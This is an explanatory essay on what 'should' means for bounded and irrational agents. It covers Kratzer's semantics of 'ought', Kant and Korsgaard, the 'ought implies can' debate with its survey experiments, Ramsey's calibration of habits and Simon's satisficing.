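# What "should" means for flawed agents, and whether it needs ideal reasoners

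## The question and its terms

A normative claim is a claim about what someone should believe or do, rather than what they actually believe or do. Examples are "you should save more for retirement" and "on that evidence you should doubt the witness". Philosophers, economists and statisticians have often explained such claims using an ideal agent, an imagined agent that has unlimited memory and computing power and makes no errors of reasoning. In the simplest version, you should believe whatever the ideal agent would believe if it had your evidence.

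No ideal reasoner exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, anyone with a body has senses of limited resolution, a limited speed of thought and an imperfect memory. Nobody disputes these limits, but philosophers disagree about whether, and how far, they should shape theories of rationality and moral action. People also make errors that they could have avoided with the memory and speed they do have. This report asks what it means to say that an agent with these flaws should believe or do something, and whether that claim needs a perfect reasoner as its standard.

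### A complaint about "should"

A short and rather impatient blog comment raises both questions. It was posted under "Uncritical Supercriticality", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence. *Seq Rerun Uncritical Supercriticality*, a later discussion page on the forum LessWrong, dates the essay to 4 December 2007 and summarises its theme: people come to think that any argument against their favourite idea must be wrong simply because it is against that idea, and a great many people have died as a result. Yudkowsky also set a rule that one must never answer an argument with violence.

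A reader signing as Rolf accepted the rule but thought it hard to justify from the agent's own point of view. He seems to have worried that someone who feels certain that violence would do good on one occasion will see that occasion as an exception. He suggested thinking of oneself as one fallible person among many, whose memories and convictions initially deserve no more trust than anyone else's. He gave philosophical majoritarianism, the view that one should lean heavily towards what most people think, as one such framework. The relevant fact is then how often people who felt that certain turned out to be right.

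Another reader objected, using "normative" as psychologists who study bias often do, to mean roughly "correct". In this sense, a "normative agent" is one who reasons as the standard requires. The dictionary sense is wider and covers anything to do with norms, so "sound" is a less confusing word here. With that substitution, the comment contains three separate claims.

Claim A is that a rule made for flawed agents does not correct them and misleads sound ones. Suppose an office adopts the rule "add half to every estimate of how long a job will take", and a job comes in that takes ten hours. An optimist who would have guessed six hours now says nine. Her error has shrunk from four hours to one, but she is no better at estimating. A colleague who would have correctly said ten now says fifteen. Under the rule, neither of them gives the right answer, which is close to what the commenter meant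 in telling Rolf that his strategy would "guarantee no normative agents".

The rule can still be a good one even if all of that is true. Let *q* be the fraction of the staff who are optimists. Without the rule, the average error is 4*q* hours. With it, the average error is *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, which is smaller when *q* is above five-eighths. Giving the rule only to the optimists would be better still, but somebody would have to know who they are, and Rolf's point was that people are bad at telling this about themselves. A member of staff who cannot tell may treat *q* as the probability that she is an optimist, and if it is high enough, she does well to add the half. Claim A assumes that she is then a sound agent following an unsuitable strategy, but she might instead be sound precisely because she follows it.

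Claim B is that nobody can choose soundly while assuming that their own choosing is unsound. This has some force if I think all my reasoning is unreliable, because I must then also doubt the reasoning by which I picked a remedy. It has much less force when the doubt is about something specific. A man who knows that he misjudges distances at night can decide in daylight to let his wife do the night driving. Rolf's doubt lies between the two, since he doubts his convictions in general but bases that doubt on evidence about how people usually fare.

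Claim C, the most sweeping, is that one can say of a flawed causal system only what it does. The commenter asks "what room for 'should' once you have assumed them flawed", and adds that there is no room even for "could" once one treats agents as causal systems. The argument from causation applies equally to agents without flaws, since even a perfect calculating machine is a causal system. If causation rules out "could", it does so for every such agent, and it rules out "should" as well if agents are required to do only what they are able to do ("ought implies can"). The argument from flaws does apply specifically to flawed agents, but it needs a premise that the commenter does not supply, that "should" applies only to an agent that already meets the standard.

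The same commenter agrees with another reader that a heuristic is "spectacularly useful" and sensible to promote. That is a recommendation to flawed people, which claim C, read strictly, does not allow. The strict reading may be unfair, since the commenter also asks for a more coherent concept of normativity, "preferably one without supernatural agents", and so may have wanted to repair the concept rather than discard it. Rolf conceded the point about the word, which he had been avoiding because the commenter had criticised his use of it before, but he kept the substance of his view. He still tried to consider himself one of an ensemble of flawed humans, and admitted that he often failed.

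### Limits and errors

"Flawed" covers two distinct conditions. A bounded agent has limited time, memory, information or computing power. An irrational agent reasons or acts less well than its resources allow.

A shopper has ten minutes before closing time to choose from forty kinds of olive oil. She compares three and buys the best of them, though the best oil in the shop may have been one she didn't compare. She is bounded, and it is hard to see what she did wrong. A man knows that his train leaves at 9:05 and that the walk to the station takes twenty minutes, but he sets out at 8:55 and expects to catch it. He is being irrational. He had all the information he needed and was able to do the sum, so more memory would not have helped him.

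The ideal agent is therefore idealised in two ways, since it has neither the limits of real agents nor their errors. If we remove only the errors, the agent is still slow, forgetful and ill-informed, but it makes the best of what it has. Such an agent needs no superhuman abilities, though it may be rare.

Much of the 2007 comment depends on whether its writer counted limits as flaws, or only irrationality. If limits count, then every agent with a body is flawed, claim C abolishes "should" for everyone, and the sound agents that claim A is meant to protect do not exist. If only irrationality counts, sound agents are at least possible, and some people may be sound about some things on some days. The comment's word "irrationalities" suggests the narrower reading, but its complaint about supernatural agents makes sense only if no limited creature could meet the standard in question.

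### Credence and coherence

Philosophers usually describe what someone should believe in terms of credences. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that something is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. A set of credences is coherent when it satisfies the laws of probability. If my credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, my credence that it will not must be 0.3, and my credence that it will rain and the match will go ahead can be at most 0.7. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains.

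Coherence is far more demanding than it looks. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth and, on the usual reading, in every mathematical truth. Consider the claim that the millionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has never looked it up will sensibly give this a credence of about one in ten, but the laws allow only 0 or 1, because the claim is either mathematically true or mathematically false. So a person can be incoherent merely because they have not done a very long calculation. By the definitions above, this is a limit rather than irrationality, and it is the plainest case of a common standard for belief that fits only the ideal agent.

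### Four things people do with "should"

The word "should" needs clarifying. Suppose Marta, after three glasses of wine, adds up a long restaurant bill in her head and says it comes to £94, when the correct total is £104.

One might say that her total should have been £104. This grades a state, here a belief, against a standard, and implies nothing about what Marta was able to do. Similarly, people say that a slow clock should be showing noon. One might instead advise her that she should use the calculator on her phone. Advice has to take account of Marta as she is, including the wine she has drunk, and it is good or bad according to what happens when someone like her follows it. One might also say that she should not accept every price on the bill while accepting a total that conflicts with them. This requirement rules out a combination of beliefs without specifying which of them she is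 to give up. Finally, a friend who has to find the missing ten pounds might say that she should have been more careful. This assigns blame, so excuses are relevant here, though not in the other cases. If the waiter's handwriting was illegible, she may not be to blame at all, even though her total is still wrong.

Claim C undermines some of these much more than others. It hardly affects grading, since one can grade a clock. It poses a serious threat to blame, since people commonly withdraw blame when they learn that someone could not have done otherwise. Advice is harder for the sceptic to dismiss, because hearing advice is one of the causes that act on a causal system. For example, Marta may well reach for her phone because someone told her to.

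Psychologists of reasoning divide the word up somewhat differently. *I. Logicism and normativism and their disconnects*, a set of course notes from Middlebury College, separates a directive "ought", which serves a goal, from an evaluative one ("You should not steal") and an epistemic one, which only expresses what is probable ("He should be able to catch his flight"). The epistemic use can be left aside, but psychologists disagree about how the other two are related. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans want a clear line between acting to reach one's goals and meeting a norm, and they think psychologists can study the former without appeal to the latter. If they are right, there is an easy reply to claim C, because "you should use the phone" would mean little more than that the phone is the way to what Marta wants. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater hold that success in reaching goals itself needs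 a norm to justify it, in which case that reply is incomplete because the norm still has to be explained.

### What "ought" means

The standard account of "ought" in linguistics comes from Angelika Kratzer, who developed it in papers from 1977 onwards. It starts with a set of fixed circumstances, which are the facts that a speaker holds constant when asking what is the best an agent can do. *F* is the set of possibilities compatible with those facts. A ranking orders the possibilities from better to worse by whatever ideals are relevant, such as the law, somebody's goals, or accuracy. Best(*F*) is the set of possibilities in *F* that no other member of *F* outranks, and "ought *p*" is true just when *p* is true in every member of Best(*F*). Linguists have refined the account, for instance to explain why "ought" sounds weaker than "must", but this core is enough here.

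Marta's bill shows how much depends on the first ingredient. Suppose the ranking puts right totals above wrong ones, and quick answers above slow ones. The evening might go in four ways: Marta sees the total at a glance; she adds in her head without a slip, which takes four minutes; she fetches her phone from her coat and uses it, which takes six; or she adds in her head, slips, and says £94.

| What the speaker holds fixed | Best possibility left open | Verdict |
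|---|---|---|
| The prices and the rules of arithmetic | She sees the total at a glance | She ought to say "£104" at once |
| Also her speed at sums | She adds in her head without a slip | She ought to add it up in her head |
| Also that tonight she will slip if she adds in her head | She uses the phone | She ought to fetch her phone |
| Also everything else, including what she will in fact do | She adds in her head and slips | She ought to say "£94" |

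The ranking is the same in every row, and the verdicts differ only because the fixed facts differ. The speakers in different rows do not contradict one another, since each is talking about a different range of possibilities. The philosopher Jennifer Carr later used this feature of Kratzer's account to interpret the dispute between ideal and bounded epistemology.

The bottom row is claim C. Once a speaker holds every fact about Marta fixed, only one possibility remains, so it is trivially the best one available, and "she ought to" means no more than "she will". Many linguists would say that "ought" does not apply here, because it requires the fixed facts to leave more than one course open. Either way, "should" is no longer useful. But the speaker chose to fix every fact, and Marta's being flawed did not force that choice. The third row takes her flaw fully into account and still yields advice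 that she might not follow. To defend claim C, then, one would have to show that the bottom row is the only legitimate one for a causal system, and the same reasoning would apply to a flawless calculator.

Kratzer's account does not settle which row to use. A friend at the table who wants the bill paid will use the third, and a teacher of mental arithmetic might prefer the second. The account also does not mention an ideal reasoner. Something like one appears in the top row, where the speaker has fixed none of Marta's limits, but the verdicts in the lower rows do not depend on it. Ranking the outcomes for a restaurant bill does not require an ideal reasoner either, since it is easy to say what makes one outcome better than another. Ranking credences is harder. If one set of credences is better than another because it is closer to coherence, then the ranking depends on an ideal agent, even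 for a speaker who holds all of the believer's limits fixed.

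## Since Kant: agents who can fail and who can comply

The 2007 commenter's argument from flaws assumed that "should" applies only to agents who already meet the standard. Immanuel Kant's theory of duty implies almost the reverse. His *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, now usually known in English as the *Groundwork*) describes a perfectly good or "holy" will, such as God's, which always wills what the moral law requires. Such a will is as subject to the law as any human will, but no imperatives hold for it. Kant writes that "ought is here out of place" because a holy will already necessarily agrees with the law.

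Kant thus separates the standard from the "ought". A holy will can be judged by the law and always meets it, so commanding, advising or rebuking it would be pointless. An imperative expresses the relation between the law and a will that may not follow it. On this view, "ought" has a use only for flawed agents.

The flaw that matters here is being liable to irrationality, in the sense introduced earlier, whether or not the agent is also bounded. A shop assistant who finds a purse on the floor may know that she should hand it in and still be tempted by the cash. More memory or faster thinking would not help her, because her trouble is that she wants something the law forbids. A holy will that was slow at sums would have the opposite problem. It would never be tempted to cheat a waiter, but it might get the bill wrong. Kant's remark leaves open whether there is anything such a will should do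 to avoid the mistake, such as use a calculator.

In the third section of the book, Kant says, roughly, that what people ought to do is what they would do of their own accord if reason alone moved them. Although this sounds like a definition of "ought" in terms of an ideal agent, a holy will follows the law because it is already the law. The law is meant to come from reason itself, and one could state it without mentioning God. Read this way, Kant's "ought" needs a standard and an agent who may miss it, and the holy will only illustrates perfect compliance.

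### Principles that nobody could break

In *The normativity of instrumental reason*, first published in 1997, Christine Korsgaard (2008) applied a similar thought to a more modest principle, that one should take the means to one's ends. Most philosophers find this principle uncontroversial, but she complains that they have said little about where its authority comes from.

One of Korsgaard's targets is an empiricist account that she traces to David Hume. On this account, a person's end is whatever she wants most, and what she does shows what she wants most. Suppose Dora wants to keep a bad tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but stays at home because she dreads the drill. She seems to be failing to take the means to her end. On this account, though, her end was to avoid the drill, and she took the means to it by staying at home. If she had gone to the dentist, her end would have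 been to save the tooth, and she would again have taken the means to her end. She can still get the facts wrong, for instance by trusting oil of cloves to cure her, but she cannot have the end, know the means and fail to take them. Korsgaard concludes that a principle of this kind guides nobody, because nothing Dora could do would violate it.

Her own view, which she finds in Kant, is that willing an end is more than wanting it, because to will an end is to commit oneself to the means. Dora can therefore commit herself to saving the tooth and still fail to act on that commitment. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* she also argues that the principle cannot stand alone, because nothing requires people to take the means to their ends unless some norm directs them to adopt certain ends.

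A follower of Hume could accept the first part of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Perhaps nobody really has an end and knowingly neglects the means. Taking the means would then just be part of having an end, and there would be no norm to explain. Korsgaard's argument shows that this account of ends is incompatible with a norm of taking the means to one's ends, but it does not show which of the two to give up. The best reason for keeping the norm is that Dora's behaviour looks so much like a real failure.

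Douglas Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguished two readings of the underlying condition. On the "logical" reading, there must be some conceivable conduct that would violate the principle. On the "imperatival" reading, the agent bound by the principle must be able to violate it. The imperatival reading is much stronger, and Lavin objects that it rules out perfect rationality, the state of an agent whose reasoning leads only to correct action. If a bookkeeper improved until she could no longer make a mistake in addition, the imperatival reading would imply that the rules of addition no longer bound her.

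Kant needs the strong condition only for imperatives. He can say that the rules still apply to the bookkeeper's sums and that nobody needs to remind her of them. Korsgaard's argument against the empiricist seems to need only the logical reading, since she objects that on the empiricist's theory nothing anybody did would count as a violation. But a false belief about cloves is not the kind of error she needs, because the principle is about acting on what one already knows.

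The reason to accept such a condition in ethics is less clear. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a University of Michigan dissertation, rejects two familiar justifications, one from Wittgenstein's remarks about rules and one from the moral importance of having alternatives. It appeals instead to what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, with which people respond to how others treat them. If that is the right basis, the condition applies mainly to blame, and we could still grade the infallible bookkeeper's sums.

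### Norms that come with being an agent

If Dora can break the principle, one may still ask what authority it has over her when she does. Constitutivists answer that the norms of action come from what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard, who develops this view in *Self-Constitution* (2009), compares actions to houses. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is bad by a standard that is part of being a house. She holds that action also has a function, which is to make a person the single author of what she does rather than a heap of competing impulses. Action does this well only when the person follows the principles of reason, including moral ones. On this view, the standard applies to everyone because nobody can avoid acting.

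If this works, flawed agents can have a norm that doesn't depend on an ideal reasoner. Dora could see what is wrong with her conduct by looking at what she was already trying to do, just as one can tell that a roof leaks without comparing the house to a perfect one.

Constitutivism has an obvious difficulty with bad action. If acting consists in conforming to the principles of reason, then someone who breaks them isn't acting at all, so she can't be acting badly or violating a norm of action. Chess has two kinds of standards. A player who slides her bishop along a row breaks the rules that define a legal move, so she hasn't made a move. A player who carelessly leaves her queen open to capture has made a legal move, but a poor one. Constitutivists need the principles of reason to be like the second kind of standard, so that someone can violate them and still be acting.

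One way to do this is to say that agents must have a certain aim but need not achieve it. David Velleman, for example, holds that action aims at a kind of self-understanding, and that an action can fall short of this aim and still be an action. Korsgaard says instead that agency comes in degrees, and that a person who acts on a bad principle is less unified and so less fully the author of what she does. That allows for bad action, but it raises the question of why someone who is already enough of an agent to get by should care about being more of one.

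*The Error Condition* (2019) raises a related worry about the principle that norms require the possibility of error. It argues that existing interpretations of the principle treat error as if it were a perfection of an action, and so undermine the norms they are supposed to make possible. It proposes a constitutivist account of capacities instead. A pianist who plays wrong notes, for example, is exercising her skill at the piano imperfectly, not using a second skill of playing wrong notes. Similarly, an agent who can err has one capacity that she may exercise badly, and erring is no part of what that capacity is for.

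In 2006 David Enoch raised an objection that threatens every version of constitutivism. Suppose a constitutivist proves that all agents aim to unify themselves. Someone might reply that she is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks this aim but is otherwise very like an agent. She need not mind if the constitutivist calls her movements mere "shmactions". To show that she is making a mistake, the constitutivist would have to give her a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and that reason cannot come from what agency involves. Similarly, a person pushing chess pieces around has no reason to try for checkmate unless she has some reason to play chess.

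Luca Ferrero and others have replied that agency is unlike chess because nobody can leave it. Anyone who asks whether they should be an agent is deliberating, which is something only agents do. Velleman made a similar point, that the question has an answer when an agent asks it and that only an agent can ask it. Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to stop playing a game is not in itself a reason to play it well. A prisoner forced to play chess all day might still wonder why he should care about winning.

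I find Enoch's answer persuasive about authority, though the replies do better on the narrower question of advice. Nobody can follow a recommendation to become a shmagent, so an adviser can ignore that option and talk to Dora about her tooth. But the adviser then relies on Dora's wanting to keep the tooth, which is closer to Hume's view than Korsgaard would like.

### Ought implies can

Philosophers have paid far more attention to "ought implies can", the condition that agents must be able to comply, than to the condition that agents must be able to fail. Philosophers usually apply "ought implies can" moment by moment, so an agent who can no longer do something is no longer required to do it.

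Kratzer's account makes the relation between the two conditions fairly precise. Let *F* be the set of possibilities that the fixed circumstances leave open. If "ought *p*" is true and there is at least one best possibility, then *p* is true somewhere in *F*, which is all that "can" requires in its simplest sense. So "ought" implies "can" as long as the speaker holds the same facts fixed for both words. For error to be possible, *p* must also be false somewhere in *F*. If every fact about Marta is fixed, "she ought to say £94" meets the first condition but not the second.

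This covers only possibility, and ability requires more. It is possible for Marta to guess the right total, but she cannot do it at will. On Ishtiyaque Haji's moderate definition, as *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* reports it, the agent must have the opportunity and be physically and psychologically able, and the result must not be strictly out of her control. Haji adds that she may also need the motivation and the know-how. The motivation condition matters a good deal, because if Dora's dread of the drill counts as an inability, she has no obligation to go to the dentist, and the principle begins to excuse almost anyone who badly wants not to do something.

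The main argument that "ought" implies "can", which *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) traces to R. M. Hare, is that the principle explains why nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do the impossible. Peter van Inwagen relies on a similar thought in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025). If someone asks which of two things she ought to do, "You ought to do X" is the right answer only if she is able to do X. This is very plausible for advice, but critics dispute whether it extends to other uses of "ought".

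In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong offered a counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Adams promises to meet Brown in the evening, then goes to a film and cannot get to Brown in time. If the principle is true, Adams has escaped his obligation by going to the film, which seems far too easy. Sinnott-Armstrong proposed that "ought" does not imply "can" but suggests it in conversation, as "some of the students passed" suggests that others failed. Telling people to do what they cannot do is normally pointless, so a listener assumes that the speaker thinks they can. But when Brown complains that Adams ought to be there by now, the suggestion disappears because Brown is not telling Adams to do anything.

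The best-known defence is Peter Vranas's paper "I Ought, Therefore I Can" (2007), which argues in three steps that the principle holds by conceptual necessity. People who have an obligation to do something have a reason to do it. They have reasons only for actions that are potentially theirs, and an action is potentially theirs only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Therefore they have obligations only where they have both. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which critics will reject if they think that Adams still has a reason to be with Brown even though he cannot act on it.

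Defenders can also explain the cinema case without giving up the principle. Adams had an obligation until he made himself unable to fulfil it, and he was wrong to do that. Now he owes Brown a phone call and an apology. I think this answers most of the objection, but it means that Brown's natural complaint, "you ought to be here", is strictly false when he makes it. Defenders still have to explain why it sounds true.

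Bart Streumer argued from reasons and deliberation that ‘ought’ implies ‘can’. In *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (2019), Henne, Semler and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, conclude that his arguments do not support the principle. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* argues that the principle is true in some contexts and false in others. That fits the point about fixed facts, since Brown holds Adams's promise fixed and ignores the film, whereas a friend at the cinema who wants to help holds the film fixed as well.

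### Beliefs are mostly not chosen

Belief is a hard case for the principle because people mostly do not choose what to believe. Someone offered £1,000 to believe, sincerely and at once, that Paris is in Portugal probably could not do it. William Alston pointed out in the 1980s that if people ought to believe only what they can choose to believe, and they can choose hardly any of their beliefs, then there is hardly anything they ought to believe.

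Sharon Ryan responded to this problem by rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can". Richard Feldman suggested that some "oughts" come with a role. A teacher ought to explain things clearly, even if she can't, and everyone has the role of a believer. On his view, "you ought to doubt the witness" means that doubting the witness is part of performing that role well. Others keep the principle but use a weaker sense of "can". Marta did not choose to believe that the bill came to £94, but she can choose to add it up again, and her belief will change if she gets a different answer. She has as much control over that belief as she has over many things people hold her responsible for.

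Role "oughts" are close to grading, which never depended on the principle. The reply from rechecking suits advice better, though it turns a claim about what to believe into one about what to do. Neither reply removes a further difficulty, which comes from Marta's limited computing power rather than her inability to choose her beliefs directly. She could easily come to have the right belief about the bill, but no amount of rechecking in her head will give her the right credence about the millionth digit of pi.

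### What people say about impossible duties

Many defenders of "ought implies can" have said that it is true because of what the words mean. *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test of this claim. Since "bachelor" implies "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will deny that Pat is a bachelor. If "ought" implies "can" in the same way, speakers who know that someone cannot do something should deny that he ought to do it.

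Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, had already run eight similar experiments online, with about forty US residents for each version of a story. In the first experiment, eighty people read about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown at the airport. On the day, either a serious car accident or clinical depression leaves him unable to go. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident version, 80 per cent chose "obligated" together with "not physically able". In the depression version, 88 per cent made the corresponding choice, but only 32 per cent agreed that Walter was literally unable to go, so that version is much weaker evidence.

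Other stories produced similar answers. In one, a girl was drowning and no human could have swum fast enough to save her, yet 95 per cent said that the bystander ought to save her but was unable to. In the last experiment, with 79 people, 85 per cent of those asked about Walter's obligation said that he was obligated but unable, whereas 97 per cent of those asked about blame said that he was unable and not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that people ordinarily reject "ought implies can" and may accept "blame implies can".

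Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording had produced the result. In the story, Walter makes a promise and then has an accident. "Obligated, but not able" is a fair summary of those events, and people may choose it without thinking that he is still obligated in hospital. The researchers gave the story to 123 people in three groups. With the original wording, 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". With the two halves of each statement swapped, the figure fell to 47.5 per cent. When the choice was between "obligated … even if" he is unable and "not obligated … because" he is unable, only 5 per cent chose "obligated". A second study asked people what they had meant. Of the 31 who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident.

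They then retold four of the stories to new groups of 127, 86, 42 and 41 people. They made the inability more obvious, asked for a personal opinion, and offered only two answers. The table shows the share of participants who said that the obligation held even though the person in the story could not fulfil it.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, after a car accident, cannot keep his promise | 80% | 1 person in 127 |
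| A playground worker, suddenly paralysed, cannot clear away broken glass | 98% ("ought"), 88% ("duty") | 14% |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A bystander, suddenly paralysed, cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

This shows how much such results depend on the question asked. Kurthy and colleagues tested whether the words "because he is unable" had prompted people's answers by leaving them out of the playground story for half the participants. Without the clause, 84 per cent still said "not obligated", compared with 88 per cent with it.

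I think they have the stronger argument about Walter, but their explanation does not cover every case. Buckwalter and Turri also told people about a bystander whose legs had been paralysed since birth, and 95 per cent said that he ought to save the girl but was unable to. He had never been able to swim to her, so those people can hardly have meant that he was obligated until he became unable. Kurthy and colleagues retold only the version with the sudden paralysis.

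Vladimir Chituc and colleagues, in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (2016), looked at inability that is the agent's own fault. In their scenario, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version he sets off in time but his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and rated their agreement, from −50 to 50, with the statement that at 11:45 it is still true that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68 per cent disagreed when his car had broken down, but 60 per cent agreed when he had chosen to stay at home. One participant explained that "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

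Henne and colleagues treat these findings and those of Buckwalter and Turri as one body of evidence against the principle. But the two conflict over blameless inability. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Walter was still obligated after his accident, while most of Chituc's denied that Adams ought to be at lunch when his car had broken down. Chituc's results agree with those of Kurthy and colleagues on that point, but they also provide evidence that many people think an agent still ought to act when the inability is deliberate, which is the kind of case Sinnott-Armstrong had in mind.

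The researchers also disagree about whether blame explains the answers. In a second experiment, Chituc and colleagues found that judgements about what the agent ought to do correlated with judgements of blame but not of ability. Among people who accepted that the agent could not keep the promise, the correlations were 0.24 for blame and 0.07 for ability, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment in the same way and found 0.40 for blame and 0.32 for ability. Neither pair of figures is strong evidence either way, because everyone in these analyses had already denied that the agent was able, so the ability scores reflect only how firmly they denied it.

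Results like these can count against the claim that "ought" implies "can" by definition. If most competent speakers say that Adams ought to do what they know he cannot, the implication is not like the one from "bachelor" to "male". A defender may reply that philosophers use a more refined "ought". Henne and colleagues answer that such philosophers would have to say what the refined concept is and why it is better, and that a principle about a special concept would no longer interest people who ask ordinary moral questions. That seems fair against anyone who appeals to ordinary language. It has much less force against Vranas's argument from reasons or Hare's from deliberation, which would have to be answered even if every speaker of English disagreed with them. The surveys also do not refute the weaker view that the principle is intuitive and true but easy to obscure. *An Analysis of Recent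 Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Cohen 2018) defends this view as an explanation of the same data.

The participants were also judging Walter and Adams as outsiders who could not help either of them. Turri later proposed, in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* (2017), that an "ought" claim both describes a responsibility and encourages someone to fulfil it, and that only the encouragement depends on ability. That would explain why people can say that Walter ought to be at the airport but would never urge him to go there while he is in hospital.

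## Since 1926: standards for minds with limits

Rechecking can correct Marta's total for the restaurant bill, but not her credence about the millionth digit of pi. We could keep the laws of probability as the standard and excuse her for falling short, or we could look for a standard that a limited mind can meet. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, looked for such a standard in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926.

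### Ramsey's human logic

Much of the essay concerns what Ramsey called the logic of consistency. Take the person who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. If he bets in line with his credences, he will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for one worth £1 if it does not. He has then spent £1.20 and will collect exactly £1. Ramsey observed that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets like this that loses him money whatever happens.

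But coherence is not enough, because a man can be perfectly coherent and still be nearly certain that yellow toadstools are safe to eat. Ramsey therefore added a "human logic", which is about what it would be reasonable to believe. Tang explains in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that this logic starts from the idea that people form opinions by habit, meaning any rule or law of behaviour, inborn or acquired. Suppose someone who sees a yellow toadstool always forms the same degree of belief that it is unwholesome. Ramsey takes this habit as given and says that the best degree of belief for it to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

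A later measure of error helps show why. The error of a credence *d* is the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If 80 per cent of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the average error is 0.8(1 − *d*)² + 0.2*d*², which equals (*d* − 0.8)² + 0.16 and is smallest when *d* is 0.8. In Kratzer's account of "ought", this means Ramsey has fixed the form of the habit, left only the credence open, and ranked the possible credences by how well they fit the facts.

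This directly answers the 2007 commenter's claim C, that one can say only what a flawed causal system does. A habit is a causal process, and one can count how often it leads to truth without assuming that the believer could have done otherwise. In a 1927 paper, Ramsey was even willing to say that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar is poisonous, meaning only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. One could grade the chicken's habit the same way.

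The counting doesn't involve a perfect reasoner either. Ramsey does identify reasonable opinion with the opinion of an "ideal person" in similar circumstances, but Tang points out that he means an ideal human being. Ramsey called always having true opinions and being certain of them an ideal "more suited to God than to man". His ideal person has the habits that are best for a human mind. This standard still depends on which possible human habits are best, a question Ramsey admitted is large and vague.

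Matching the frequencies, which philosophers now call calibration, is also not enough. Suppose it rains in Bali on 70 per cent of days, and a forecaster announces a 0.7 chance of rain every morning, even under a clear sky. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of little use. Suppose also that it rains on 90 per cent of days in the wet half of the year and 50 per cent in the dry half. A colleague who announces 0.9 in the wet half and 0.5 in the dry half is calibrated too, but her average squared error is 0.17, against 0.21 for the first forecaster. Tang has proposed that a credence should match the frequency of truth given the evidence it is based on, and that the believer should have no fuller evidence that points to a different number. He finds an early version of this idea in Ramsey's remarks on memory, where the right degree of confidence depends on how often a specific feeling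 of remembering goes with a real event.

A habit can also lead to truth by luck. If every yellow toadstool happened to be poisonous, a person who only guessed that yellow ones are poisonous would have a habit that always led to truth. Ramsey suggested in a note that when an accident lies behind a habit, we should judge the wider habit of forming such habits. Guessing the properties of things from their colours mostly leads to error, so the guesser is still judged poorly. But any belief comes from many habits, some described more widely than others, and Ramsey left no rule for choosing between them.

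Tang also stresses that the frequencies count whether or not the believer knows them. This makes human logic good for grading beliefs but harder to use as advice, since someone looking at a toadstool may have no idea what proportion of toadstools would make her ill.

### Satisficing

Someone who needs advice needs a procedure she can carry out with the information she has. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how organisations make decisions, described one in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists had assumed an agent who has a complete ranking of outcomes and can calculate which action would bring the best one. Simon replied that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations when a situation is at all complex.

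Simon's procedure begins with an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. The agent examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The aspiration level rises if satisfactory alternatives are easy to find. If they are hard to find, it falls, or the agent searches more widely. Simon later called this satisficing. It can save a great deal of work. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In each of two test positions, he examined fewer than a hundred lines by looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best one.

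Simon's other example is a man selling his house, who counts anything over $15,000 as satisfactory. An obvious objection is that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and he may have to answer each before seeing the next. Setting the acceptance price is harder, and Simon worked out the best way to do it in an appendix. On any day, the seller should accept only offers above what he could expect to get by refusing and then setting his prices optimally on the remaining days.

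For example, suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. On the third day he has to take whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse $12,000. His prospects at the start of the second day are therefore worth $16,000, the average of $15,000, $15,000 and $18,000. So on the first day he should refuse anything below $18,000.

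The calculation is easy, but it requires the seller to know the chances of every offer on every future day. Simon thought most sellers lack this knowledge and make do with "a more bumbling kind of rationality". Such a seller doesn't need to calculate probabilities. He starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and gradually adjusts until he gets an offer he accepts.

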